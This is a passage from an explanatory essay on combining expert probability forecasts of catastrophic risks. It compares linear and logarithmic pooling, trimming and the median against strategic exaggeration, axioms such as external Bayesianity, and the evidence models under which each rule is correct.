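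When forecasters are overconfident and mostly agree, the linear pool has the opposite problem and stays too narrow. Interior trimming corrects this by dropping the forecasts in the middle. Dropping the economist's 2% forecast, for example, raises the pool's standard deviation to 1.9 points.

The authors tested both methods on the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters, which regularly ask economists for probabilities of different rates of inflation and growth, and found that trimmed pools can outperform the linear pool. Taylor and Taylor report that, in the US data, exterior trimming helped with inflation, where the forecasts were underconfident, and interior trimming helped with growth, where they were overconfident. The authors used past outcomes to identify which problem they had. In *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts*, Grushka-Cockayne, Jose and Lichtendahl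 model overconfident forecasts that follow past data too closely. In their model, ranges based on the mean contain the outcome too often, ranges based on the median contain it too rarely, and a trimmed average does better than either. Trimming also improved the accuracy of random forests, a machine-learning method that averages hundreds of simple models.

These results don't transfer easily to a tail risk. In the inflation example, the untrimmed pool gives a 0.48% chance that inflation will exceed 6%. Exterior trimming narrows the forecast as a whole moderately, but it cuts this chance to 0.046%, because nearly all of the probability came from the economist at 4%. Interior trimming would increase a dogmatic outlier's influence. In the example panel with a tenth member at 90%, dropping the two middle forecasts raises the average from 11.3% to 13.7%.

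### Exaggerating to move the result

*Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) quotes Galton's complaint that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness". A sensible forecaster can gain the same power by reporting a more extreme forecast than they believe. Suppose the tenth member of the example panel believes the risk is 5%, knows the other nine forecasts and wants the published figure to be as close to 5% as possible.

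| Rule | Result if she says 5% | Closest she can get to 5% | What she must say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.79% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.39% | 5% | 99.9965% |
| Winsorized mean | 2.31% | 3.31% | 10% or more |
| Trimmed mean | 2.23% | 2.85% | 10% or more |
| Trimmed mean in log-odds | 1.49% | 1.63% | 10% or more |
| Median | 1.50% | 1.50% | Exaggerating gains nothing |

Under the linear pool, she can get exactly 5% with a forecast that few would question. She can also reach 5% under the logarithmic pool, but only with a forecast that would reveal what she is doing. If a member who believes 0.1% wants a lower figure and reports 0 instead, the linear pool falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point, and the trimmed mean, the winsorized mean and the median don't change. She can, however, push the logarithmic pool as low as she likes.

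The median resists exaggeration because it depends only on how many forecasts lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If a forecaster's belief is above the median, reporting a higher number changes nothing. She can move the median only by reporting a number below it, which pushes it further from her belief. As Krumer and colleagues recount, the economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that honesty is a dominant strategy under the median, meaning that no other report can serve her better, whatever the others do. The proof assumes that she always prefers a result closer to her own view.

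This protection is slightly weaker on panels with an even number of members, where the median is the average of the two middle forecasts. If the tenth member believes 1.5% and reports it, the median is 1.25%. If she reports 2%, the median rises to 1.5%, so she can move it to her actual estimate by exaggerating. Panels with an odd number of members don't have this problem.

Ordinary trimming helps less than one might expect when everyone exaggerates. Louis and colleagues analysed a group with an odd number of members who know one another's views and can coordinate. If the group uses the mean, or any trimmed mean that keeps more than the middle report, each member whose view is below the eventual result reports 0, and each member whose view is above it reports the maximum. At most one member, whose view equals the result, has reason to report something in between. Their formula gives the following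 results for the nine ordinary members of the example panel.

| Forecasts dropped at each end | Everyone honest | Everyone strategic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear pool) | 2.54% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.83% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.50% | 3% |
| 3 | 1.33% | 2% |
| 4 (median) | 1.00% | 1% |

Without trimming, the most worried member brings the average to her own estimate of 10% by reporting 90%, since the other eight have all reported 0 and can go no lower. With one forecast dropped at each end, the average instead matches the second most worried member's estimate. On a tail risk, members who want a higher figure always have more room to exaggerate than those who want a lower one. Trimming more forecasts gradually reduces this advantage, but it disappears only when the median alone is left.

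Louis and colleagues also tested their predictions on 135 students in Cyprus. In groups of five, the students repeatedly chose a number from 1 to 100, and each earned more the closer the group's result was to a number assigned to her. Under the simple mean, results were on average 4.6 points from the prediction for strategic players and 8.5 from the prediction for honest ones. When the rule dropped the highest and lowest votes, the distances were 6.3 and 9.4. Under both rules, most votes were at either end of the scale. Under the median, votes were much closer to the students' assigned numbers. However, the students were acting on preferences, not estimating facts, and a risk analyst with a reputation to protect may exaggerate less.

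Krumer and colleagues looked for such restraint among judges of freestyle skiing in the halfpipe. Until the 2018/19 season, the scores of all five judges counted. After that, panels usually had six judges, and the highest and lowest scores no longer counted, though the published results still showed them, marked as deleted. In 29,383 scores, judges had favoured skiers from their own country by 0.365 points on a 100-point scale before the change. Afterwards the bias was 0.125 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But the fall of 0.24 points is not statistically significant either, and from 2019/20 an automatic alert also flagged judges whose scores were far apart. The study is therefore consistent with trimming making people more honest, but doesn't establish it.

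Banks had stronger motives to misreport when they submitted the figures behind Libor, formerly the main benchmark for interbank interest rates. Libor was a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions, but banks still manipulated it. In *Are interest rate fixings fixed?*, Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam calculated how far up to three banks acting together could have moved the rate under different rules. They found that enlarging the panel and using the median instead of a trimmed mean both substantially reduced the effect of individual banks.

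### Adversarial experts

Guo and Kong (2025) proved in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* that under certain conditions trimming is the best possible defence against adversarial experts. In their model, n experts each receive a signal, high or low, about whether an event will happen. Honest experts report their signals. Up to k adversaries know the truth and everyone else's reports, can collude, and report whatever does the most harm. The aggregator turns the number of "high" reports into a probability. Guo and Kong measure her regret, which is her expected loss minus that of an ideal aggregator who sees only the honest reports and knows how the signals arise.

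If the loss is the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, and the share of adversaries is below a certain bound, the rule with the smallest worst-case regret is the trimmed mean with k reports dropped at each end. When x of the n experts say "high", it gives

p = (x − k) / (n − 2k)

or 0 if x is at most k, and 1 if x is at least n − k. With ten experts and one possible adversary, three warnings produce a probability of 25%, and a single warning produces 0. The aggregator has to know k. If she misjudges it, her regret grows roughly in proportion to the error.

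These conditions are hard for a catastrophe panel to meet. Absolute loss is not a proper scoring rule, since someone who believes 30% minimises her expected loss by saying 0. Under squared loss (the Brier score, for a yes/no question), the best rule no longer jumps to 0 or 1, and it depends on the event's prior probability and the reliability of the signals. Guo and Kong prove that an aggregator who knows neither can do no better than to answer 50% whatever the experts report.

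The model also assumes that a single high signal makes the event more likely than not. If the prior probability is 1%, the signal would have to be more than 99 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one is not, and few warnings about the next century are that strong.

The theorem's most serious limit is that it covers reports of a simple "high" or "low", whereas members of a risk panel give probabilities. Guo and Kong show that when experts give probabilities on a yes/no question, a single adversary can defeat every possible rule, however many honest experts there are. Suppose one expert knows the truth and says 100%, the adversary says 0, and the remaining eight know nothing and say 50%. If the truth were the opposite, the informed expert would say 0 and the adversary 100%, and the aggregator would receive the same ten numbers. No formula that uses only those numbers can tell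 the two cases apart, so the best worst-case answer is again 50%. To do better, the aggregator needs to find out which of the two extreme forecasters knows something.

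## Which axioms does each rule satisfy?

A pooling rule cannot tell an informed extremist from an uninformed one, but it can treat their forecasts consistently or inconsistently. Theorists therefore write down conditions, called axioms, that one might want any sensible rule to meet, and then prove which rules meet them. Six properties matter for a risk panel:

- External Bayesianity: when everyone learns the same evidence, pooling the forecasts and then updating the result gives the same answer as updating each forecast and then pooling.
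- Additivity: if two events cannot both happen, the pooled probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their pooled probabilities.
- Dependence on each event's own probabilities alone: the pooled probability of a pandemic depends only on what the members say about a pandemic. As Dietrich and List note, Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that this is equivalent to marginalization, meaning that adding other events to the questionnaire, or removing them, changes nothing.
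- Unanimity: if all members give an event the same probability, so does the pool.
- Zero veto: one forecast of 0 makes the pooled probability 0.
- Bounded influence: no single member can push the result as close to 0 or 1 as she likes.

| Rule | External Bayesianity | Additivity | Own probabilities alone | Unanimity | Zero veto | Bounded influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
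| Logarithmic pool, each event separately | Yes* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logarithmic pool, normalized over a list of outcomes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if members agree on every outcome | Yes | No |
| Trimmed mean | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Winsorized mean | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trimmed mean in log-odds | Yes* | No | Yes | Yes | Not from a single 0 | Yes |
| Median, odd panel | Yes* | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

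*On a single yes/no question.

The last three columns are quick to check. If all members give an event the same probability, the mean or median is that probability, so every rule that handles events separately preserves unanimity. One member can move the linear pool by at most her weight, but she can move the logarithmic pool without limit. Trimming, winsorizing and the median keep the result within the range of the other members' forecasts.

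### Updating before and after pooling

Suppose two forecasters with equal weights put the probability of a catastrophe at 1% and 50%. They then learn of a warning sign that both consider ten times more likely if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Each forecaster's odds rise tenfold. The first forecaster's go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 9.2%, and the second's go from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 90.9%.

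| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled forecast before the warning | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| Pool first, then update the pooled figure | 77% | 50% |
| Update each forecast first, then pool | 50% | 50% |

The linear pool gives two answers to the same question from the same information, depending on when the staff did the averaging. (Both pools give 50% in the last row only because 9.2% and 90.9% happen to lie almost symmetrically around it.)

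The logarithmic pool passes for a simple reason. Shared evidence adds the same amount, b, to everyone's log-odds, here ln 10 or 2.3. Because the weights add up to 1, the pooled log-odds also rise by b:

w₁(ℓ₁ + b) + … + wₙ(ℓₙ + b) = (w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ) + b

De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2021), in *Combining probability distributions*, give the same proof for forecasts of a continuous quantity.

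A dogmatic outlier makes the linear pool's inconsistency much worse. When the tenth member of the example panel says 90% and the same warning arrives, pooling first gives 56% and updating first gives 25%. If the panel instead receives equally strong reassuring evidence, pooling first gives 1.3% and updating first gives 5.0%. The logarithmic pool gives 19% after the warning in either order.

If a pooling rule is not externally Bayesian, members have a reason to argue about when to pool. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, recall an illustration by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in which panelists try to gain influence by insisting that the group pool their opinions before an experiment's result is known. Under an externally Bayesian rule, the timing doesn't affect the result, so members have no reason to argue about it. The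 group also doesn't need to reconvene when data arrive, since anyone can update the published figure.

The linear pool can avoid the inconsistency if its weights change with the evidence. *Opinion Pooling*, by Elkin and Pettigrew, sets out a theorem Raiffa proved in 1968, that a linear pool updates correctly if each member's weight is multiplied by the probability she had assigned to the evidence, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the warning sign had a 20% chance of appearing if the catastrophe was coming and a 2% chance if it wasn't. The 1% forecaster then gave the warning a probability of 2.2%, and the 50% forecaster gave it 11%. Their weights shift from half each to 17% and 83%, and their updated forecasts of 9.2% and 90.9% pool to 77%, the same result as when the staff pooled first. The book also includes a theorem by Albert Madansky about fixed weights. With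 these, pooling first and updating first give the same result only if one member has all the weight, or if the members agree either on how probable the evidence was or on how probable the event is once they have it.

The requirement that the weights add up to 1 also rules out extremizing, which multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1 to push the forecast away from 50%. With a factor of 2, the shared warning is counted twice if the forecasters update on it before their forecasts are pooled. Elkin and Pettigrew say that rules of this kind satisfy external Bayesianity, but their definition covers only evidence that rules out some of the listed outcomes, not evidence that merely makes one outcome more likely.

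Counting every member's evidence in full would be right if each member had learned something different. But Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* proves that no rule can treat both private and shared evidence correctly. On a yes/no question, if evidence that reaches one member must raise the pooled log-odds by b, then evidence that reaches all n members, one after another, raises them by n times b, whereas external Bayesianity allows only b.

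### Is the logarithmic pool the only rule that passes?

Writers on forecasting, including De Carvalho and colleagues, often call logarithmic pooling the only externally Bayesian pooling operator. The theorems behind this claim have conditions that people who repeat it tend to leave out.

Christian Genest proved the first of these results in 1984. As Faria and Smith state it, each member forecasts a continuous quantity, such as the number of deaths, by giving a density, a curve showing how likely each value is. Genest assumed that the same formula applies at every value and that, apart from a final rescaling, the pooled curve's height at a value depends only on the heights of the members' curves there. Under these assumptions, the only externally Bayesian rules are logarithmic pools and dictatorships.

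Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, let the formula differ from one outcome to another. Their theorem also covers many cases with separate outcomes, provided that one can divide the possibilities into at least four sets that are not negligible. The pooled probability (or density) of an outcome x is then proportional to

g(x) · f₁(x)^w₁ · … · fₙ(x)^wₙ

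where f₁ to fₙ are the members' forecasts, the weights add up to 1 but may be negative, and g is a fixed positive function. If g is constant and no weight is negative, this is the ordinary logarithmic pool. Otherwise the group can have a built-in preference for some outcomes, even when no member shares it, and still be externally Bayesian. Faria and Smith call the assumption that each outcome depends only on its own forecasts "strong and rather arbitrary", especially when the forecasts concern several variables at once.

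Dietrich does without that assumption. His theorem needs more than two outcomes, at least one of which every member considers possible. It also requires that small changes in the forecasts never make the pooled probabilities jump, and that the pool gives all outcomes equal probability when every member does. Only logarithmic pools with weights adding up to 1 then pass. This result depends on including evidence that rules outcomes out completely. In the older framework, where every probability stays above zero, Dietrich notes that other rules, whose weights depend on the forecasts, also pass.

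A single yes/no question has only two outcomes, so none of these theorems covers it. Let F be any rule that turns the members' log-odds into pooled log-odds. External Bayesianity then requires only that a common shift passes straight through:

F(ℓ₁ + b, …, ℓₙ + b) = F(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) + b

Setting b to −ℓ₁ gives every rule with this property:

F(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) = ℓ₁ + h(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ − ℓ₁)

The pooled log-odds must equal one member's log-odds plus h, where h can be any function of the differences between members' log-odds. Shared evidence leaves these differences unchanged.

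The median of an odd panel gives the same result whether the staff pool or update first. Shared evidence preserves the order of the forecasts, so the middle member stays in the middle and her odds rise by the same factor as everyone else's. For the nine ordinary members of the example panel, the median rises from 1% to 9.2% after the tenfold warning. The trimmed mean in log-odds also gives the same result in either order, rising from 1.25% to 11.2%, because shared evidence never changes which members are trimmed. The ordinary trimmed mean does not, giving 15.7% if the staff pool first and 14.4% if they update first. The median of an even panel also depends on the order, unless it is calculated as the midpoint of the two middle forecasts in log-odds.

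On a yes/no question, a pooling rule can satisfy external Bayesianity and still ignore a lone dogmatist, so the property is no reason to accept the logarithmic pool's extreme sensitivity to near-zero forecasts. Satisfying it is also weak evidence that a rule is good, since a rule that always reports the highest forecast probability of catastrophe does so too.

Forecasts of exactly 0 are a problem even where the theorems apply. Dietrich proves that if members' forecasts may conflict so completely that every outcome gets a 0 from at least one member, only dictatorships satisfy the conditions of his theorem. A non-dictatorial rule must therefore break one of those conditions or exclude such sets of forecasts.

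### Adding up exclusive events

Risk panels often ask about several catastrophes, or about several causes of one catastrophe. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a small example of what can go wrong. Exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen. The first expert gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, the second gives 25%, 50% and 25%, and the third gives 25%, 25% and 50%. Each event receives one forecast of 50% and two of 25%.

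| Rule, applied to each event separately | Each event | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 33.3% | 100% |
| Logarithmic pool | 32.5% | 97.4% |
| Median | 25% | 75% |

The trimmed and winsorized means give the same results as the median when one forecast is dropped or replaced at each end. The logarithmic pool gives "A or B" 67.5%, because it is the complement of C, but the separate probabilities for A and B add up to only 65%.

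The linear pool is always additive, because a weighted average of sums is the sum of the weighted averages. It is also the only additive rule that applies one formula to every event separately. Let D be that formula, and let a and b be the lists of the members' probabilities for two exclusive events, A and B. The pooled probabilities of A, of B and of "neither" must add up to 1, and so must those of "A or B" and "neither". Comparing the two sums gives

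D(a + b) = D(a) + D(b)

A formula that adds in this way and never leaves the range from 0 to 1 must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, and the weights must add up to 1 because an event that is certain to happen has a pooled probability of 1. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved a more general version, in which the formula may differ between events. As Dietrich and List state it, if there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools preserve unanimity and calculate each event's pooled probability from the members' probabilities for that event alone. Together with Madansky's theorem, this means that only a dictatorship can have both properties and also be externally Bayesian.

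One can avoid the conflict by asking experts about fewer events. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, note that real committees may want probabilities for a blizzard and for a rise in interest rates, but not for "a blizzard or a rise in interest rates". If the questionnaire omits such combinations, some non-linear rules remain coherent. For a single yes/no question, coherence requires only that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, and every rule in the table meets this requirement.

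The logarithmic pool produces only a small discrepancy in the three-event example, but the discrepancy can be very large for tail risks. Suppose three specialists study three different causes of human extinction, only one of which can occur first. Each puts her own cause at 10% and the other two at 0.1%, so all three agree that the total risk is 10.2%. The linear pool gives 3.4% for each cause, which adds up to 10.2%. The logarithmic pool gives 0.48% for each, or 1.4% in total. The median gives 0.1% for each, or 0.3% in total, so a reader who added up the published medians would get about one thirty-fourth of the agreed total.

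### Normalizing and the choice of outcomes

The usual fix for the logarithmic pool is to normalize it. For each outcome, one raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results together, then rescales these products so that they add up to 1 across the outcomes. In the three-event example, each event then gets a probability of one-third.

The repair needs a fixed list of exclusive outcomes, and the pooled probability depends on that list. If the staff ask only "A or not A?", A gets 32.5%. If they also ask about B and C and normalize, A gets 33.3%, although nobody's estimate of A has changed. Mennen objects that the direction of this change is predictable, because splitting "not A" into parts can raise the pooled probability of A but never lower it.

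The reason is that geometric means lose something when an event is split. Suppose two members with equal weights give b₁ and b₂ to one part of an event and c₁ and c₂ to the other. Then

(b₁ + c₁)(b₂ + c₂) − (√(b₁b₂) + √(c₁c₂))² = (√(b₁c₂) − √(c₁b₂))²

The right-hand side is never negative, so the geometric mean for the whole event is at least as large as the sum of the geometric means for its parts. The two are equal only when the members agree on the relative likelihood of the parts.

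Splitting an outcome can even change a probability on which everyone agrees. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, Stefan gives the reverse, and both give no rain 50%. Pooling over "rain" and "no rain" leaves "no rain" at 50%, but pooling over "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain" raises it to 51.5%.

The effect is much larger for the three extinction specialists. If the staff ask only for the total risk, the logarithmic pool gives 10.2%. If they ask about the three causes and "no extinction", and then normalize, the total is 1.5%. Someone can therefore lower the figure by dividing the catastrophe into many causes, or raise it by dividing survival into many scenarios. Dietrich and List call this agenda manipulation. Rules that pool each event using only the probabilities assigned to that event are immune to it.

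10.2% isn't obviously the better answer, though. The specialists agree on the total but disagree completely about its source. If each is right about her own field, the total is about 30%, and if each is right to dismiss the other two, it is about 0.3%. Dietrich and List argue in general that the pooled probability of a combined event such as "snow or wind" should be allowed to depend on people's separate opinions about snow and wind. Normalized logarithmic pooling does use the separate forecasts, but its result is much closer to the low ones. Giving each specialist more weight in her own field is an appealing alternative, but then the linear pool no longer guarantees that the probabilities add up.

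Normalizing leaves the zero veto in place. Pettigrew and Weisberg note in *Geometric Pooling* that the method works for two people only if at least one outcome gets a probability above zero from both. If each of the three specialists gave exactly 0 to the other two causes, the pool would rule out all three causes, and the panel would report no risk of extinction.

### Annual and century-long forecasts

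Forecasters state the same risk over different periods, so the staff have to convert the figures to a common period. If a member believes the risk is the same every year, an annual probability q corresponds to 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰ over a century. Pooling the annual figures and then converting often gives a different answer from converting first.

The example panel's tenth member forecasts a 90% risk per century, which corresponds to about 2.3% a year. The linear pool of the century-long forecasts is 11.3%, while the linear pool of the annual forecasts is 0.25% a year, or 22% over a century. The logarithmic pool gives a risk over a century of 2.3% from the century-long forecasts and 2.0% from the annual ones. For a panel with an odd number of members, the median gives the same answer both ways, because the conversion keeps the forecasts in order.

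The linear pool's answer doubles because of the outlier. Her annual risk, summed over a century, comes to far more than 100%, but her century-long forecast cannot exceed 100%. Averaging the annual figures also treats the 0.25% risk as constant, although each year without a catastrophe is evidence against her forecast. By Raiffa's formula, fifty such years would reduce her weight from 10% to 3.4%, and the linear pool's annual risk would fall with it. Averaging the century-long forecasts allows for this, so 11.3% is the figure consistent with treating the members' forecasts as rival theories, one of which is right.

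A panel should therefore collect and pool forecasts for the period the decision concerns. If it publishes a linear pool of one-year forecasts, readers cannot safely convert the result to a forecast for a century.

### Is external Bayesianity worth having?

With fixed weights, external Bayesianity prevents a group from learning which members to believe. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the problem with two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, wondering whether a horse called Sugar will win today. Daniel thinks she very probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she very probably didn't. When a newspaper reports that she won, it seems natural to give Daniel more weight because he made the better prediction, as Raiffa's formula does. Mennen makes the same objection to the logarithmic pool, and the statistician Dennis Lindley complained in 1985 that its weights could not respond to what the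 group learned about its members.

The objection matters most when someone is dogmatic. Suppose one forecaster says exactly 0, a colleague says 50%, and they start with equal weights. They then receive three independent warnings, each ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The warnings raise the colleague's forecast to 99.9% but leave the dogmatist's at 0.

| Way of combining them | Before the warnings | After three warnings |
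|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, weights revised by Raiffa's formula | 25% | 99.7% |
| Linear pool, fixed weights | 25% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool, fixed weights | 0 | 0 |

Revising the weights reduces the dogmatist's share of the linear pool from 50% to 0.2%. With fixed weights, the linear pool can never rise above 50% and the logarithmic pool can never leave 0. Revising the weights by the same formula wouldn't move the logarithmic pool off 0, because the dogmatist has a veto at any weight above zero. If the dogmatist had said one in a trillion instead of zero, revising would help. After the three warnings, the logarithmic pool would be 0.1% with equal weights and 99.9% with the revised ones.

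This is a strong argument against keeping the weights fixed forever, but a weaker one against external Bayesianity for handling a single piece of news. When members agree on what a warning means, the one who predicted it better did so only because she already thought the catastrophe more likely. Her forecast has already risen in response to the warning. Whether she also deserves more weight depends on why the members disagreed before it.

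Revising the weights also achieves little when no catastrophe occurs, as is usual with a tail risk. After a century without one, a member who had put the risk at 0.1% gains only 11% in weight relative to one who had put it at 10%, since both expected a quiet century. Warning signs can distinguish between such members much better. But the panel can use them only if its members have said in advance how likely each sign would be with and without a coming catastrophe, and a dogmatist may deny that a near miss is evidence at all.

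### Learning the weights across questions

Defenders of the logarithmic pool can reply that external Bayesianity requires fixed weights only while a group updates on one question. The group can choose different weights for the next question, based on how its members have done so far.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* gives a method for learning the weights of a logarithmic pool. The aggregator starts with equal weights. Before each question she announces her weights, then sees the forecasts and the outcome, and shifts weight in the direction that would have improved her logarithmic score. She has to choose the weights before seeing the forecasts, because otherwise she could pick weights that produce almost any answer she liked. For example, if the forecasts are 90% and 50%, a weight of 39% on the first gives a logarithmic pool of 70%, the same as the equally weighted linear pool.

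The paper measures her regret, meaning how much worse her total score is than that of the best fixed weights chosen with hindsight. Over T questions, the expected regret grows no faster than √T · log T, so the average per question shrinks towards zero. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 reduces the bound on that average only fivefold.

The theorem assumes that members are calibrated, and a dogmatist who says 0 is calibrated only if the event cannot happen. Its guarantee therefore protects the aggregator against members who know little, but not against one who is certain and wrong.

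The linear pool needs no such assumption. If a member has weight w, the pool gives every outcome at least w times the probability she gave it. If ten members start with equal weights and the aggregator revises them by Raiffa's formula after every question, the pool gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least one-tenth of the probability that the best member gave it. The pool's total logarithmic score is therefore at most ln 10, or about 2.3, worse than the best member's, however many questions there are and however badly the other members do. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* also cites earlier work showing that an aggregator can compete with the best fixed linear weights, with regret that grows only logarithmically with the number of questions.

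Other methods use data to update the weights within a single problem. De Carvalho and colleagues treat the weights of a logarithmic pool as unknown and give them a probability distribution. In one of their examples, four experts expect a device to survive with a probability of 95%, 80%, 90% and 70%, and it then survives nine trials out of ten. These results update the estimated survival probability and the weights together, although De Carvalho and colleagues warn that some data cannot determine the weights.

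Faria and Smith instead relax external Bayesianity. Members first agree on which variables directly affect which others. Their weights can then differ from one variable to the next and depend on the values of earlier variables. A virologist could have more weight on whether a virus will escape from a laboratory, and an epidemiologist on how far it will then spread. The group still updates consistently on evidence that respects the agreed structure.

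All of these methods need outcomes to learn from. A panel on extinction can get outcomes only from other questions, such as those about near misses, smaller disasters or short-range forecasts, and must then assume that a member who does well on those is also more reliable about extinction.

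## What must be true of the forecasters for each rule to be right?

A pooling rule can satisfy every axiom we set for it and still return the wrong probability. The right answer depends on how the forecasters arrived at their numbers, and in particular on whether they hold rival theories, share the same evidence or have separate evidence. Tammet and colleagues therefore write down complete models of how two forecasts and an outcome come about, and an extreme forecast means something different in each. For each model, they derive the correct combined probability and check it by simulating at least 100,000 rounds.

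### One forecaster is right, and nobody knows which

The linear pool gives the correct probability whenever exactly one of the forecasts applies and each forecaster's weight is the probability that hers is the one. Suppose someone asks a yes-or-no question about "Cambridge" and is equally likely to mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of "yes" is 30% for one city and 80% for the other, the overall probability of "yes" is half of 30% plus half of 80%, or 55%, which is the linear pool.

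A risk panel fits this model if its members hold rival theories of the danger, one theory is right, and the aggregator cannot tell which, even after seeing the forecasts. An extreme forecast is then the probability of catastrophe if that forecaster's theory is right. On a panel of ten, a 90% forecast adds nine percentage points to the pooled estimate, which is justified if the forecaster has a one-in-ten chance of being the one who is right.

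The philosopher Toby Ord, who often reasons this way, gives an example of how it affects decisions. The choice is between a certain 10 and a gamble that pays 500 if it succeeds. One expert puts the probability of success at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If the experts are equally likely to be right, the gamble is worth 25.25 on average, and it would still be worth about 25 if the second expert had said one in a billion. Under the logarithmic pool, the gamble is worth about 5, less than the certain 10, and it would be worth almost nothing with the one-in-a-billion estimate.

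Averaging probabilities is not always right under this model. In another of Ord's examples, two experts put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, so they expect it to last 10 and 1,000 years. The average of those lifetimes is 505 years, whereas the linear pool of the annual probabilities, 5.05%, would suggest about 20 years. If one of several theories is right, the quantity to average is the one the decision depends on.

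### The same evidence, or the same distortion

If all the forecasters start from the same prior, see the same evidence and reason correctly, they all give the same number, so the logarithmic pool, the linear pool, the trimmed mean and the median are all exact. If there is an outlier, someone has misread the evidence.

Tammet and colleagues also found a case that distinguishes the rules. Two forecasters start at 50%, and each has independent evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1, so together they should reach 16 to 1. If each doubles her log-odds and reports 16 to 1, her extreme forecast overstates moderate evidence, but the logarithmic pool still gives the correct 16 to 1 because averaging the log-odds offsets the doubling.

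But the exaggeration has to grow with the size of the panel. Ten forecasters who each have independent evidence for odds of 2 to 1 should together reach 1,024 to 1. The equally weighted logarithmic pool returns that figure only if each forecaster multiplies her log-odds by ten and reports 1,024 to 1.

A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggested a more plausible kind of distortion, in which each forecaster starts from the true log-odds and adds a random error. If the true probability is 1% and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the logarithmic pool and the median both approach 1% as the panel grows, because the errors cancel. The linear pool approaches 4.4%, because upward errors add more percentage points than downward errors remove. Mennen replied that the logarithmic pool is still not exact on a small panel, and the reader agreed. With one forecaster, it returns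 her number, whereas someone who knew about the error would correct for it.

### Separate evidence

If each forecaster has evidence that the others lack, the correct probability can lie outside the range of the forecasts. Two forecasters who start at 50% and independently reach 80% have each found evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Combining their evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, while both pools give 80%.

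The correct rule works out each member's evidence by dividing her odds, oᵢ, by the odds everyone started from, o₀. It then applies all the evidence to the starting odds once:

o = o₀ · (o₁/o₀) · … · (oₙ/o₀)

Multiplying the forecasters' odds without correcting for their shared prior would count that prior n times. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) reports that Dietrich and List drew the same distinction, favouring geometric pooling when forecasters share information and multiplication when their information is private.

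The prior matters a great deal for tail risks. Suppose everyone starts at 1%, and two forecasters with independent evidence each reach 5%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by about five, so the correct probability is 21.5%. The usual way of extremizing pushes forecasts away from 50%, so extremizing the pooled 5% by a factor of 2 would lower it to 0.28%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) avoids this mistake by measuring extremeness from the base rate. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain then counts as more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%.

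In this model, an extreme forecast reflects strong evidence and should have its full effect. If the nine ordinary members of the example panel had started from a 1% prior and held independent evidence, the correct combination of their forecasts would be 5.0%. Adding a tenth member at 90% would raise it to 98%, and adding a member at one in a million instead would lower it to about one in 190,000. A tenth member who repeated the 1% prior would not change the result.

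These figures depend on an agreed prior, which a panel on an unprecedented catastrophe may not have. With a prior of 0.1%, the same nine forecasts would pool to near certainty, and with a prior of 10%, they would pool to one in four billion. Nobody should believe either result. The most likely reason for such extreme answers is that nine real experts do not hold nine independent bodies of evidence.

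The experts' evidence must also be independent in the sense that, once we know whether the event will happen, learning one expert's evidence does not help predict another's. Lichtendahl and colleagues' model of loan defaults shows how easily this condition can fail. Two experts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, which gives an estimate of 50%, and each has seen two past loans. The first saw two defaults and now estimates 75%, while the second saw one and stays at 50%.

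If the forecasters looked at four different loans, three of them defaulted, and the correct probability that the next borrower defaults is 66.7%. If they had one loan in common, they saw three loans and two defaults, and the correct probability is 60%. The linear pool gives 62.5%, between the two. Multiplying the odds gives 75%, which is too high in both cases, because past loans are evidence about the default rate and only indirectly about the next borrower. Past wars and near misses are likewise evidence about how often disasters happen.

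### Some of the forecasts are mistakes

Trimming suits a panel where a few forecasts carry no information, perhaps because someone misread the question or wants to manipulate the result. On such a panel, an extreme forecast is more likely than a moderate one to be uninformative.

Guo and Kong's proof that trimming is the best defence in their setting also assumes that all honest experts share a prior and are equally accurate. Their model therefore has no honest expert who knows much more than the rest, so trimming can never discard one. Even when trimming removes only mistakes, the aggregator still has to decide how to combine the remaining forecasts. She should average the probabilities if the remaining forecasters hold rival theories, and the log-odds if they have made random errors in log-odds.

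### What the wrong rule costs

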